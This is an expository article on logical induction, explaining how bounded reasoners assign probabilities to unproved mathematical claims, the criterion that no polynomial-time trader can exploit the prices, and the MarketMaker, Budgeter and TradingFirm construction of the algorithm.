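# Logical induction: how bounded reasoners assign probabilities to mathematical and empirical claims, and when one may defer to another

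## Logical uncertainty and why ordinary probability theory cannot express it

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to claims that it could settle only by long calculation or proof. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Mathematicians routinely have degrees of confidence in claims that nobody has proved. One such claim is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture. It is hard to say how much it should rise, and ordinary probability theory does not help. A related question is when such a reasoner may rely on somebody else's probabilities, or on those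 it will hold after more thought.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone can know exactly which program the computer runs and still not know what it will output. If the input was fixed by a coin toss she did not see, her uncertainty is empirical. She cannot work out how the coin landed by thinking; she has to look, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising her probabilities when she does. If she knows the input but has not worked out what the program does with it, her uncertainty is logical. The program might, for example, compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. She already has every fact she needs and could remove the uncertainty by thinking longer.

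Most practical cases mix logical and empirical uncertainty. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a program that can read another program's source code but may have to act before it has a proof of what the other will do. Until then, it needs some degree of confidence about what the other will do.

Now let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true, though she does not know it. For any claims A and B such that A implies B, the probability axioms give:

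1. P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not-A and B), because either A or not-A holds.
2. P(A and B) = P(A), because A implies B, which makes "A and B" equivalent to A.
3. So P(B) = P(A) + P(not-A and B), which is at least P(A).

Probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as she is of anything that implies it. A true statement φ about a digit of π follows from arithmetic, so she must be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same holds for every theorem, however long its shortest proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

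### Terms from logic and computing

A sentence is a claim in a formal language with no free variables, so it makes a definite assertion. For example, "Program p on input 7 outputs 0" can be written in symbols as a sentence. A theory, written Γ, is a set of axioms that a program can list. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The last sentence of a proof is a theorem. A refutation of a sentence φ is a proof of not-φ.

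Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic has independent sentences, which have neither a proof nor a refutation in the theory. For example, "Peano arithmetic never proves a contradiction" is independent of Peano arithmetic, assuming its axioms are true.

A function is computable if some program returns the right value for every input. A program can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic by generating proofs, but no program can decide for every sentence whether it will appear on the list. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the size n of its input, such as n³. For n = 100, that is a million steps, while a program that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible" because they have no neater definition.

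### The Dutch book argument

In one argument for the probability axioms, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a betting price. Someone who gives a claim probability 0.6 will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. If she gives 0.6 to both "program p on input 7 outputs 0" and "program p on input 7 outputs 1", a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $1.20. At most one of them can pay, so she loses at least 20 cents whatever the program does.

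A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts it. Probabilities are coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A standard theorem shows that coherent probabilities obey the axioms of probability.

Suppose she prices the ticket on φ at 10 cents, which looks right for a digit she knows nothing about, but the digit is in fact a 4. Then φ is false in every logically possible state of the world, so her loss counts as guaranteed. A bookmaker who has done the calculation can sell her the ticket and keep the 10 cents at no risk. By de Finetti's standard, her sensible price was irrational. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks.

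### Attempts before 2016

I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. He wanted probabilities that could change through thought alone, and he proposed a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner might satisfy. This removes some impossible demands, but it does not determine which probability the reasoner should assign before she has finished thinking.

Haim Gaifman's 1964 work instead made full coherence over sentences precise. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states the central theorem and tentatively credits it to him. Probabilities that give every axiom of Γ probability 1 are coherent exactly when they come from a probability measure over the models of Γ, which are the structures where all its axioms hold. P(φ) is then the chance that φ holds in a model drawn at random. This describes uncertainty about independent sentences well, since they hold in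 some models and fail in others. It cannot represent uncertainty about the digits of π, because any provable claim about them holds in every model and so has probability 1 from the start.

Leonard Savage illustrated the practical absurdity with a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, a person who must bet would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted 2012) drops the assumption that people are logically omniscient. A person must give a logical truth probability 1 only when she knows it to be one, and she may hold B less probable than A until she learns that A implies B. Hacking leaves open what she should believe before then. A mathematician who suspects an implication but hasn't proved it has some reason to bring her probabilities closer together, but Hacking's rule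 doesn't specify how close.

The most developed attempt came from the philosophy of science. Clark Glymour had objected that, for a Bayesian, old evidence cannot support a new theory. Astronomers had known of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein used it in 1915 to argue for his theory of gravity. But if the evidence e already has probability 1, then P(h given e) = P(h) for any hypothesis h, so e gives h no support. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), traced the problem to the assumption that reasoners are logically omniscient. He argued that in such cases a scientist's confidence rises on discovering that h entails e, which an omniscient reasoner would already know. He also thought it absurd to hold logical and empirical knowledge to different standards, since failing to know the least prime above a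 million is no more irrational than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

Garber first considered letting probabilities evolve. When the reasoner learns that h entails e, she sets P(e given h) to 1 and then restores coherence as best she can. But she can do this by raising P(h), lowering it or leaving it unchanged, and the rule doesn't specify which. Worse, if e is old evidence, P(e given h) is already 1, so under the rule she changes nothing.

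His own proposal was to treat "h entails e" as one more unanalysed claim and to condition on it as one would on an observation. The possible states of the world are then all the ways of marking the few claims under discussion true or false. A state in which h fails to entail e counts as possible even where logic excludes it, so a reasoner who is unsure of the entailment is not open to a Dutch book. To give the word "entails" some content he required that

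P(A and B and [A entails B]) = P(A and [A entails B]),

which says that someone certain of A, and certain that A entails B, is certain of B. He proved that a reasoner can meet this condition and still be uncertain about almost every entailment. In his worked example e is certain and the remaining probability divides as follows:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
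| h false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Before the discovery P(h) is 0.4. Afterwards it is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the old evidence has done some work after all.

The whole result depends on the figure of 0.3, though, and nothing in the account determines it. If the top row were 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row 0.3 and 0.3, Garber's condition would still hold and P(h) would still be 0.4, but the same discovery would lower it to 0.25. Garber showed that coherent uncertainty about entailment is possible, which many people had doubted, but he did not show how probable an unproved entailment should be. His reasoner must also still know every tautology of her small language, and he left the question of whether the historical cases fit to later work.

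### What a good method should do

Without an agreed solution, people working on the problem listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen:

1. Computable approximability: a program can assign the probabilities and refine them.
2. Coherence in the limit: the probabilities approach a coherent set.
3. Approximate coherence: they come close to coherence along the way, so that claims known to exclude each other sum to at most 1 before anyone can settle either.
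4. Statistical patterns: where nothing better is available, a claim gets the frequency with which similar claims are true, such as 10% for "the nth digit of π is a 7".
5. Calibration: of the claims at 30%, about 30% turn out true.
6. Non-dogmatism: no claim stays stuck at 1 without a proof, or at 0 without a refutation.
7. Uniform non-dogmatism: the axioms of any consistent theory that a program can list have, taken all together, a probability above 0.
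8. Universal inductivity: given enough time, the reasoner does as well as Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, an uncomputable ideal that matches every computable predictor up to a constant error.
9. Approximate Bayesianism: she has conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem.
10. Introspection: if she knows something, she knows that she knows it.
11. Self-trust: she expects her later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones.
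12. Approximate inexploitability: nobody can run a Dutch book against her in practice.
13. Gaifman inductivity: as the instances of "for every x, ψ(x)" that she has seen approach all of them, her probability for the general claim approaches 1.
14. Efficiency: the method runs fast enough to be useful.
15. Decision rationality: she can direct her thinking at the claims that matter for a decision, and spend no more on them than the decision needs.
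16. Counterpossible questions: she can say something sensible about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false.
17. Old evidence: a new theory gains support from known facts that it turns out to explain.

They designed their algorithm to meet only numbers 1 and 12, and they derive 2 to 11 from those. They concede that how well it meets some of these is debatable, because several hold only asymptotically and the errors may shrink slowly. It fails 13, 14 and 15, and they say it is unclear whether it meets 16 and 17.

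Number 13 is a different sort of failure from the other two, because no program could have it together with 1 and 2. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute coherent probabilities that give every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1. If one could, it could also go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and add each one, or its negation, to a list, always choosing so that the whole list keeps a positive probability. At least one choice always works, and the program can find it by computing the probabilities precisely enough. The resulting list would be computable and consistent, contain every theorem and decide every sentence, which Gödel's theorem shows is impossible.

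A program can still produce a sequence of probabilities that becomes coherent in the limit, and *Inductive Coherence* (2016) takes this approach. One early scheme, from Abram Demski in 2012, assigns probability 1 at stage n to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. But coherence in the limit is a very weak guarantee. Mercier and colleagues point out that someone who knows only that a program's outputs converge cannot tell at any finite step how far off the current value is, or even whether it is too high or too low. A reasoner could assign probability 1 to both "p outputs 0" and "p outputs 1" until p halts, correct herself then, and still count as coherent in the limit.

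Stronger conditions on the limit can easily demand too much. Gaifman proposed that the probability of "for every x, ψ(x)" should equal the limit of the probabilities that its first n instances all hold. Mercier and colleagues show that in arithmetic this condition leaves no uncertainty. Peano arithmetic proves every true claim that some number passes a mechanical check, since one can exhibit the number. Gaifman's condition gives the false claims of that form probability 0, then fixes the probability of each more complex sentence from its simpler instances, one "for every" or "there is" at a time. Every true sentence therefore gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so no program can produce estimates that converge to these probabilities.

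The remaining demand is for good guesses before the proofs arrive, judged by a standard that a program can meet. Arithmetical truth is too high a standard, and so is safety from every possible bookmaker, because some bookmaker always knows a theorem that the program doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit the bookmakers' computing power. They require that no betting strategy that runs in polynomial time can win without bound while risking only a bounded amount.

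## The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues make this requirement exact by defining what the reasoner has proved so far, what prices she offers, who trades with her and when a trader has beaten her. Time is counted in days, starting from day 1.

### Definitions

The deductive process is a computable procedure that lists more theorems each day. D_n is the finite set of sentences it has listed by day n. The process never withdraws a sentence, so D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 ⊆ …. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. The process may be slow and badly directed, as long as it eventually rules out everything that contradicts the theory Γ, and nothing else.

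On day n the reasoner publishes a price list P_n that assigns each sentence φ a price P_n(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. A share of φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and she must buy or sell any number of shares at the listed price. A single program must generate the whole sequence of lists. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, filled in one column at a time. Writing the prices down separates what she already knows from what she could work out. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long sum of ones is even.

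A world W is an assignment of true (1) or false (0) to every sentence. Many such assignments contradict Γ, and no program can determine which ones do, so the definition uses a weaker check. W is propositionally consistent with D_n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and follows the usual rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if". For example, not-φ must be true in W exactly when φ is false. The check covers only how these words join sentences, so a world can pass even if it makes the 87,653rd digit of π both a 7 and a 4, until D_n contains sentences that rule this out. The worlds that pass the check are called the plausible worlds on day n, and the set of them is written PC(D_n). This set shrinks as D_n grows.

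A trader is a betting strategy. Each day it places an order for so many shares of each of finitely many sentences, where a negative number means a sale. The numbers may depend on every price up to and including today's, but they must vary continuously with those prices. Formally, each number comes from a formula built out of prices and fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a restricted form of division that can never divide by zero. If the formulas give ξ_1 shares of φ_1, ξ_2 shares of φ_2 and so on up to ξ_k shares of φ_k, the day's trade is

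T_n = ξ_1(φ_1 − P_n(φ_1)) + … + ξ_k(φ_k − P_n(φ_k)).

Each bracket stands for one share bought at today's price. A trader is efficiently computable if some program can output its formulas for day n in time polynomial in n.

Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first and sells three of the second and one of the third. It spends $3.60 and takes in $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47. In any world where 1 + 1 = 2, its four shares are worth $4 and it owes nothing on the three it sold. It is 53 cents ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead if it is false.

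That calculation gives the value of the trader's holdings in a world. In general, one adds up the trades so far and replaces each sentence by 1 or 0 as W dictates, which gives

W(T_1 + … + T_n).

The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over every day n and every world W in PC(D_n), are bounded below but not above. Its possible gains then grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed amount.

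The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. A sequence of price lists that satisfies it is a logical inductor over the deductive process D. In slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues state the criterion as the condition that if a trader's plausible worth is bounded below, it is also bounded above. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm searches each day for prices at which a weighted mixture of traders can gain almost nothing.

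### Two examples

Suppose the reasoner prices both φ and not-φ at 0.6 every day. Each day, a trader sells one share of each and takes in $1.20. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents. After n days it is 0.2n dollars ahead in every plausible world. Its worth never falls below zero and has no upper limit, so it exploits the prices.

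This trader sells the same amount each day, which works only because the error never changes. Another trader can match its order to the error. Let s = P_n(φ) + P_n(not-φ) − 1, and let the trader sell s shares of each sentence. It takes in s(1 + s) and owes s, so it gains s² in every plausible world. If the prices add up to less than 1, s is negative, so the trader buys instead and still gains s². If both prices stay at 0.6, it gains only 4 cents a day, but the total grows without limit. A logical inductor's prices may therefore be wrong about φ and not-φ every day, but the errors must shrink fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite.

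In the second example, φ and ψ cannot both be true, but the deductive process has not yet shown this, and a share of either costs 0.7. A trader again sells one share of each.

| World | Sale brings in | Trader owes | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is true | $1.40 | $0 | +$1.40 |
| Exactly one is true | $1.40 | $1 | +$0.40 |
| Both are true | $1.40 | $2 | −$0.60 |

Until the deductive process rules out the bottom row, the holding could lose 60 cents. A trader that makes this sale on each of 100 days could lose $60. If the deductive process then rules out the bottom row, the trader's holdings are worth at least $40, and they gain at least 40 cents more on every later day that the prices stay the same. The possible loss never exceeded $60, so this trader exploits the prices too.

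Profiting from a new pair of sentences each day is harder. Suppose that the sentences in every pair are mutually exclusive, but the proofs get longer, so the deductive process falls further behind. A trader that sold every pair immediately would eventually win every bet. But its unsettled bets, and therefore its possible losses, could grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the prices. A more cautious trader sells one pair and waits until the deductive process has ruled out both sentences being true before selling another. It never risks more than 60 cents and gains at least 40 cents on each pair.

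The cautious trader has to find out when a bet is settled, but the deductive process may take far longer than polynomial time to run. In their proofs, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow n steps on day n for each check of an earlier day's theorems, and the trader treats a bet as open until one of these checks finishes. This can delay the trader enormously, but the delay doesn't matter because the definition depends only on whether the gains eventually pass every limit.

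### Continuous trades

The definition excludes a trader that buys one share of a sentence if the price is below 0.5 and sells one share otherwise, because its order jumps from +1 to −1 at 0.5. If the definition allowed this trader, no prices would satisfy the criterion.

The proof uses a sentence χ_n that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. If the reasoner prices χ_n below 0.5, it is true, and the trader buys a share worth $1 for less than 50 cents. If she prices it at 0.5 or above, it is false, and the trader sells a worthless share for at least 50 cents. Either way the trader gains at least 50 cents. It waits for each bet to settle before making the next, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk. This trader would exploit any prices that a program could produce.

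A continuous version of this trader buys one share at any price up to 0.49 and sells one at any price from 0.51. At a price p between these, it buys 100(0.5 − p) shares, where a negative number means selling. At 0.5 it does neither, so the reasoner can safely offer that price. If any trader follows a continuous rule and buys a sentence at one price but sells it at another, then at some price in between it does neither.

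Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as limited precision, meaning that a trader cannot react sharply to a tiny difference in price. They argue that something like it is strictly necessary if the market is to price statements about its own prices accurately. The restriction limits traders only slightly. A trader designed to buy below 0.7 can increase its purchases gradually as the price falls from 0.7 to 0.69 and still profit from any larger error.

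Hiding today's prices from the traders would also avoid the circularity, but it would rule out many useful strategies. For example, the trader that sells both φ and not-φ needs no information about φ, but it does need to compare their prices today. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a version in which traders cannot see prices and can only sample answers of "true" or "false", drawn with the listed probabilities.

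### Bounded losses and unbounded gains

Without the definition's limit on losses, any trader with unlimited possible gains would count as exploiting the prices, and no prices could avoid exploitation. Take a sentence φ that is independent of the theory, so that on every day some plausible worlds make it true and others make it false. Suppose one trader buys a share of φ each day and another sells one. At a price of p, the buyer gains 1 − p in the worlds where φ is true, and the seller gains p in the worlds where φ is false. These two gains add up to $1 a day, so over time at least one trader's total possible gains grow without limit.

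The definition allows finite gains because no reasoner can prevent them. If φ is true and the reasoner prices it at 10 cents on day 1, the trader "buy one share of φ on day 1" gains 90 cents. An equally short trader exists for every fact she has not yet worked out. But a trader is a program of fixed length, so it can store only finitely many such facts. To keep gaining without limit, it must exploit a mistake she never corrects or use a rule that keeps finding new ones, and in either case she has failed to learn something she could have learned.

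### Worlds instead of truth

If each share were valued by whether its sentence is actually true, no program could satisfy the criterion. For every true sentence of arithmetic, there is a trader that buys one share of it every day. This trader could never lose, and it would gain without limit unless the price went to 1. A similar trader sells shares of each false sentence. The reasoner's prices would therefore have to converge to arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem shows no program can achieve. In set theory, people also disagree about whether some independent sentences have a truth value at all.

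Traders could instead be paid only when the deductive process lists the sentence they hold, but this would miss some obvious pricing mistakes. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is then at least $5 ahead in every plausible world, although the deductive process will never list either sentence it bought.

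The criterion uses propositional consistency because it is much easier to check than full consistency with Γ. For finitely many sentences and a finite D_n, a truth table is enough. If only the worlds fully consistent with Γ counted, the seller of φ and ψ at 0.7 would have no possible loss, even before anyone had proved that φ and ψ exclude each other. But no program can tell which worlds those are, so the algorithm couldn't keep track of how much each trader might lose, which it has to do.

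### Polynomial time

The definition must also limit the traders' computing time. Without a limit, a trader could run the reasoner's own program to find today's price of χ_n before writing its order. It could then write a fixed order to buy or sell one share. This order is continuous because it doesn't vary with the prices, and the trader wins exactly as the excluded one did. Any program that produces prices would lose to some such trader. The reasoner must therefore do more computation than any single trader can.

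Garrabrant and colleagues largely agree with the objection that the choice of polynomial time is arbitrary. They write that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a less capable inductor that runs faster, and that a looser limit would give a more capable one that runs slower. In their shorter 2017 paper, they add that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. They chose it because it is convenient in proofs that build one trader out of others. If a polynomial-time program runs another one n times, the whole still takes polynomial time, whereas running an n²-step program n times takes n³ steps. The algorithm would work just as well with linear-time traders, but the resulting prices would lack some of the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues prove.

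The reply shows that the method does not depend on the choice, but it also leaves a family of standards for good reasoning rather than a single one. Prices that no n²-step trader can exploit may still be exploitable by an n³-step trader, and the theory does not determine which standard a reasoner ought to meet.

The limit also doesn't correspond to any amount of real time, because n is only the number of the day. Suppose the reasoner took a sequence of price lists that satisfied the criterion and republished each list unchanged for a very long run of days, with the deductive process slowed to match. Traders would eventually have time to run her program, and the same lists would fail the criterion. Whether the lists satisfy the criterion therefore depends on the traders' speed relative to hers and to that of the deductive process, not on how fast she reasons in real time.

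### Comparison with the Dutch book condition

De Finetti's condition applies to one set of prices at one moment, and a single guaranteed loss, such as 10 cents on a wrong digit of π, violates it. Under the logical induction criterion, one such loss doesn't matter. Suppose that on day n the reasoner charges 10 cents for the claim that the digit of π in position 2ⁿ is a 7. To exploit her, a trader needs a polynomial-time rule that picks out digits for which 10 cents is the wrong price, and the rule must keep finding them forever without risking more than a fixed sum. Nobody knows such a rule, so her price is reasonable even though each digit is already fixed.

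Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as a weakening of the Dutch book condition. It limits the bookmaker's computing power, allows finite losses, and does not treat a theorem as true until the deductive process has proved it. But it is stricter in another way. A Dutch book has to guarantee a profit, whereas a trader can exploit the prices by risking a fixed sum for possible gains that grow without limit, even if those gains occur only in some of the plausible worlds. For example, suppose the price of an independent sentence sinks towards 0. Each day's prices may be coherent, so no Dutch book exists. But a trader can keep buying shares as they get cheaper, spending no more than a dollar in total, and its holdings grow without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true.

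This affects how much support the betting argument gives. Someone who accepts a Dutch book is certain to lose money, which most people regard as a defect, but a reasoner who sells ever cheaper shares in an independent sentence may never have to pay out. One can still say that she was wrong to offer unlimited winnings for a limited stake, but that is a further judgement, not part of the original argument. Garrabrant and colleagues rest their case partly on the analogy with Dutch books and partly on the many good properties that follow from the criterion. When losses are only possible, the case has to rest mainly on those properties.

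### Objections about finite losses and foreknowledge

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change a logical inductor's prices in any way on finitely many days and still have a logical inductor, because the criterion tolerates finite losses. They give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. A trader can place only a finite order that day, so it makes only a finite profit. The same holds if the prices are nonsense for the first million days. Any finite run of price lists can therefore be the start of a logical inductor, so nobody can tell from a finite run alone that the prices did not come from one.

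No computable reasoner can avoid every finite loss, but that doesn't mean every finite loss is acceptable. A stricter criterion might limit a trader's winnings according to its complexity, so that simple strategies could make only small profits.

The algorithm does something like this. According to the August 2016 slides, Garrabrant and colleagues set its prices against a growing pool of traders, and every trader joins the pool before it has earned too much. The pool's total wealth, with complex traders given less weight, stays bounded. Prices of 0 on day 23 would satisfy the criterion but could lose far more than the algorithm would ever lose to a simple trader. So the objection is stronger against the criterion as a definition of good reasoning than against the algorithm.

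The criterion has a similar gap because it concerns one deductive process at a time. A program could contain its own copy of the deductive process and run the algorithm on that copy, ignoring any theorems it received as input. Its prices would satisfy the criterion for that process but would not respond to theorems from a different one. Requiring a single program whose prices satisfy the criterion for every deductive process it might receive would close the gap. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm already meets this stronger requirement, since it takes the deductive process as an input.

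Even for the algorithm, one cannot tell from a bound on a trader's total winnings on which days the mistakes will occur. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that no program can compute in general how long the prices will take to become good.

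## The logical induction algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing a program that is one. A subroutine called MarketMaker takes one trader's order and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Budgeter, another subroutine, limits how much a trader can lose. TradingFirm uses Budgeter to combine all the efficiently computable traders into a single large trader. Each day, the algorithm runs MarketMaker on this trader's order.

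### MarketMaker

A trader's order for day n consists of formulas, so a program can compute what the trader would buy or sell at any prices before setting them. If the order involves k sentences, a list of their prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each sentence. MarketMaker gives every other sentence a price of 0.

To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting them. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

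new price of φ = max(0, min(1, P(φ) + shares of φ bought at prices P)).

Adding shares to prices is odd, but the rule maps every point of the cube to a point of the cube. It is also continuous, because the trader's formulas are. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous function from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. If the rule leaves a sentence's price unchanged, the trader either makes no trade in that sentence, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0. A share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0, so at the fixed point the trader makes no profit in any world.

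Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to find this point, and its coordinates may be irrational. MarketMaker goes through all the lists of rational prices one at a time and stops at the first where the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Only the truth values of the k sentences affect the gain, so there are at most 2ᵏ cases to check for each list. The search always ends. The trader's largest gain over these cases is at most 0 at the fixed point and varies continuously with the prices, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ for every list of prices close enough to that point, and some of those lists are rational.

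If MarketMaker sets the prices every day, the trader's total gain in any world is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so the trader does not exploit them.

### One sentence and two traders

Suppose the order combines the orders of two traders who trade only in φ. At price p, the first buys 2(0.9 − p) shares and the second buys 0.3 − p. Their total demand is 2.1 − 3p, which is zero at p = 0.7. At that price, the first trader buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4.

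MarketMaker only has to come close to this price. On day 1 it allows a gain of 50 cents, so any price from about 0.42 to 0.88 works. By day 10 it allows only a tenth of a cent, so the price must be between about 0.699 and 0.7004.

In this example, the adjustment rule turns p into 2.1 − 2p, cut off at 0 and 1. It leaves 0.7 unchanged, but applying it repeatedly from another starting price does not lead to 0.7. From 0.6, the price goes to 0.9, 0.3, 1 and 0.1, then alternates between 1 and 0.1 forever. The rule shows that a suitable price exists, but MarketMaker still has to search for it.

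MarketMaker limits only the traders' combined gain, so one trader's losses can offset another's gains. At a price of 0.7, for example, the first trader gains 12 cents if φ is true and the second loses 12 cents. This offsetting causes a problem when one trader's losses have no limit. If one trader gained a dollar every day while another lost a dollar, their combined gain would be zero, and MarketMaker would accept the prices even though the first trader was exploiting those prices.

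### Budgeter

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. In a world W, the money the trader has left on day n is

b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁),

and −W(Tₙ) is what it would lose there on today's order. If the order would lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world, Budgeter scales it down until the trader can afford it in all of them. Formally, it multiplies Tₙ by the smallest value, over all worlds W in PC(Dₙ), of

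1 / max(1, −W(Tₙ) / (b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁))).

Once a trader's original orders would have reduced its worth to −b in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders. It does not change a trader that never reaches this limit.

Suppose that the first trader in the example has a budget of $1 and has already lost 96 cents on other sentences. With 4 cents left, it can afford only 0.04/p shares of φ at price p. The second trader still has plenty of money and sells p − 0.3 shares. The amounts match when 0.04/p = p − 0.3, which gives p = 0.4. At that price the first trader's original order was one share for 40 cents, which Budgeter cuts to a tenth of a share. Because the first trader has lost most of its budget, the price is 0.4 instead of 0.7.

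The original order would have taken the trader past its limit if φ were false, so Budgeter cancels all the trader's orders from the next day on, even if φ later turns out to be true. The second trader then sets the price alone, at 0.3.

Budgeter is also the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process. MarketMaker considers every combination of truth values for its k sentences, including those that contradict known theorems. Once the deductive process lists a theorem, no plausible world makes it false, so a trader can buy it for less than $1 without risk. Traders that keep selling it below $1 lose money in every plausible world until their budgets run out. The theorem's price therefore rises towards 1 over time. The algorithm doesn't set the price to 1 when the theorem is listed, so it may still be well below 1 some days later.

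Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the program receives little information. If one numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic, the program's input is just a series of statements such as "number 8,517 is false" and "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true". It has no other information about what the sentences mean.

### TradingFirm

TradingFirm needs a list of all the efficiently computable traders, but no program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The list therefore pairs every program with every polynomial f. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for f(n) steps and uses an empty order if the program has not produced a valid one by then. Every entry is efficiently computable, and every efficiently computable trader appears at least once.

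The kth trader joins the firm on day k, so the firm has only finitely many traders on any day. A good trader may have to risk a large sum before it profits, and no single budget would be enough for all of them. The firm therefore includes a copy of each trader with every budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars, and it gives each copy a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Its order for day n is

Fₙ = the sum over all k and b of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (trader k's order under budget b).

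A program can compute this sum even though it has infinitely many terms. The amount trader k could have lost by day n has a computable upper bound. Every copy with a budget above that bound places the same order, so the program can add up their weights and treat them as one copy.

A copy with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars. Over all k and b these amounts add up to $2, so the firm never loses more than $2 in any plausible world.

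The weights also determine how quickly a trader loses influence on the prices. The copies of trader k have a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ. When the trader's possible losses reach $1, Budgeter stops the copy with the $1 budget, which had half of this weight. Each further dollar of possible loss stops the next copy and halves the trader's remaining weight and influence again.

The full algorithm, which Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA, sets the prices for day n by

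Pₙ = MarketMaker(Fₙ, P₁, …, Pₙ₋₁).

The firm builds its order from the earlier prices and leaves today's prices as variables in the formulas. MarketMaker then searches for values of those variables. In a comment on Yuan's article, Oscar Cunningham calls the firm a "super-bookie" and notes that it is computable but not efficiently computable. The firm is therefore too slow to count as a trader under the criterion, but the algorithm's prices still resist exploitation by it.

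### Why no trader can exploit the prices

Suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploited the prices.

1. The trader appears in the firm's list, say in place k. The firm leaves out its orders from before day k, but this changes its worth by no more than a fixed amount, so what remains of the trader still exploits the prices.
2. Its possible losses stay below some whole number of dollars b. Budgeter therefore never changes the copy with budget b.
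3. That copy has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ in the firm, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. In every plausible world, the firm's worth is therefore at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (the trader's worth) − 2.
4. The trader's possible worth has no upper limit, so the firm's has none either. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's worth below $1 in every world, which is a contradiction.

So no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, and the algorithm is a logical inductor.

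The third and fourth steps also limit each trader's winnings. If trader k always risks less than b dollars, then 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (its worth) − 2 is less than 1, so from day k on it wins less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the tenth trader, with less than $1 at risk, the limit is $6,144.

At 10 cents a day, that trader could keep winning for 61,440 days. If it also bet its winnings, starting with 90 cents and gaining 10 per cent a day on bets that settle immediately, it would reach the limit in about three months. Some traders in the list do reinvest this way, so when bets settle quickly, the algorithm has to correct a simple, persistent error faster than the limit alone suggests.

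### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions to make the theory clear rather than the program fast, and they call its running time "abysmal". They give no formula for the running time because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the rational prices.

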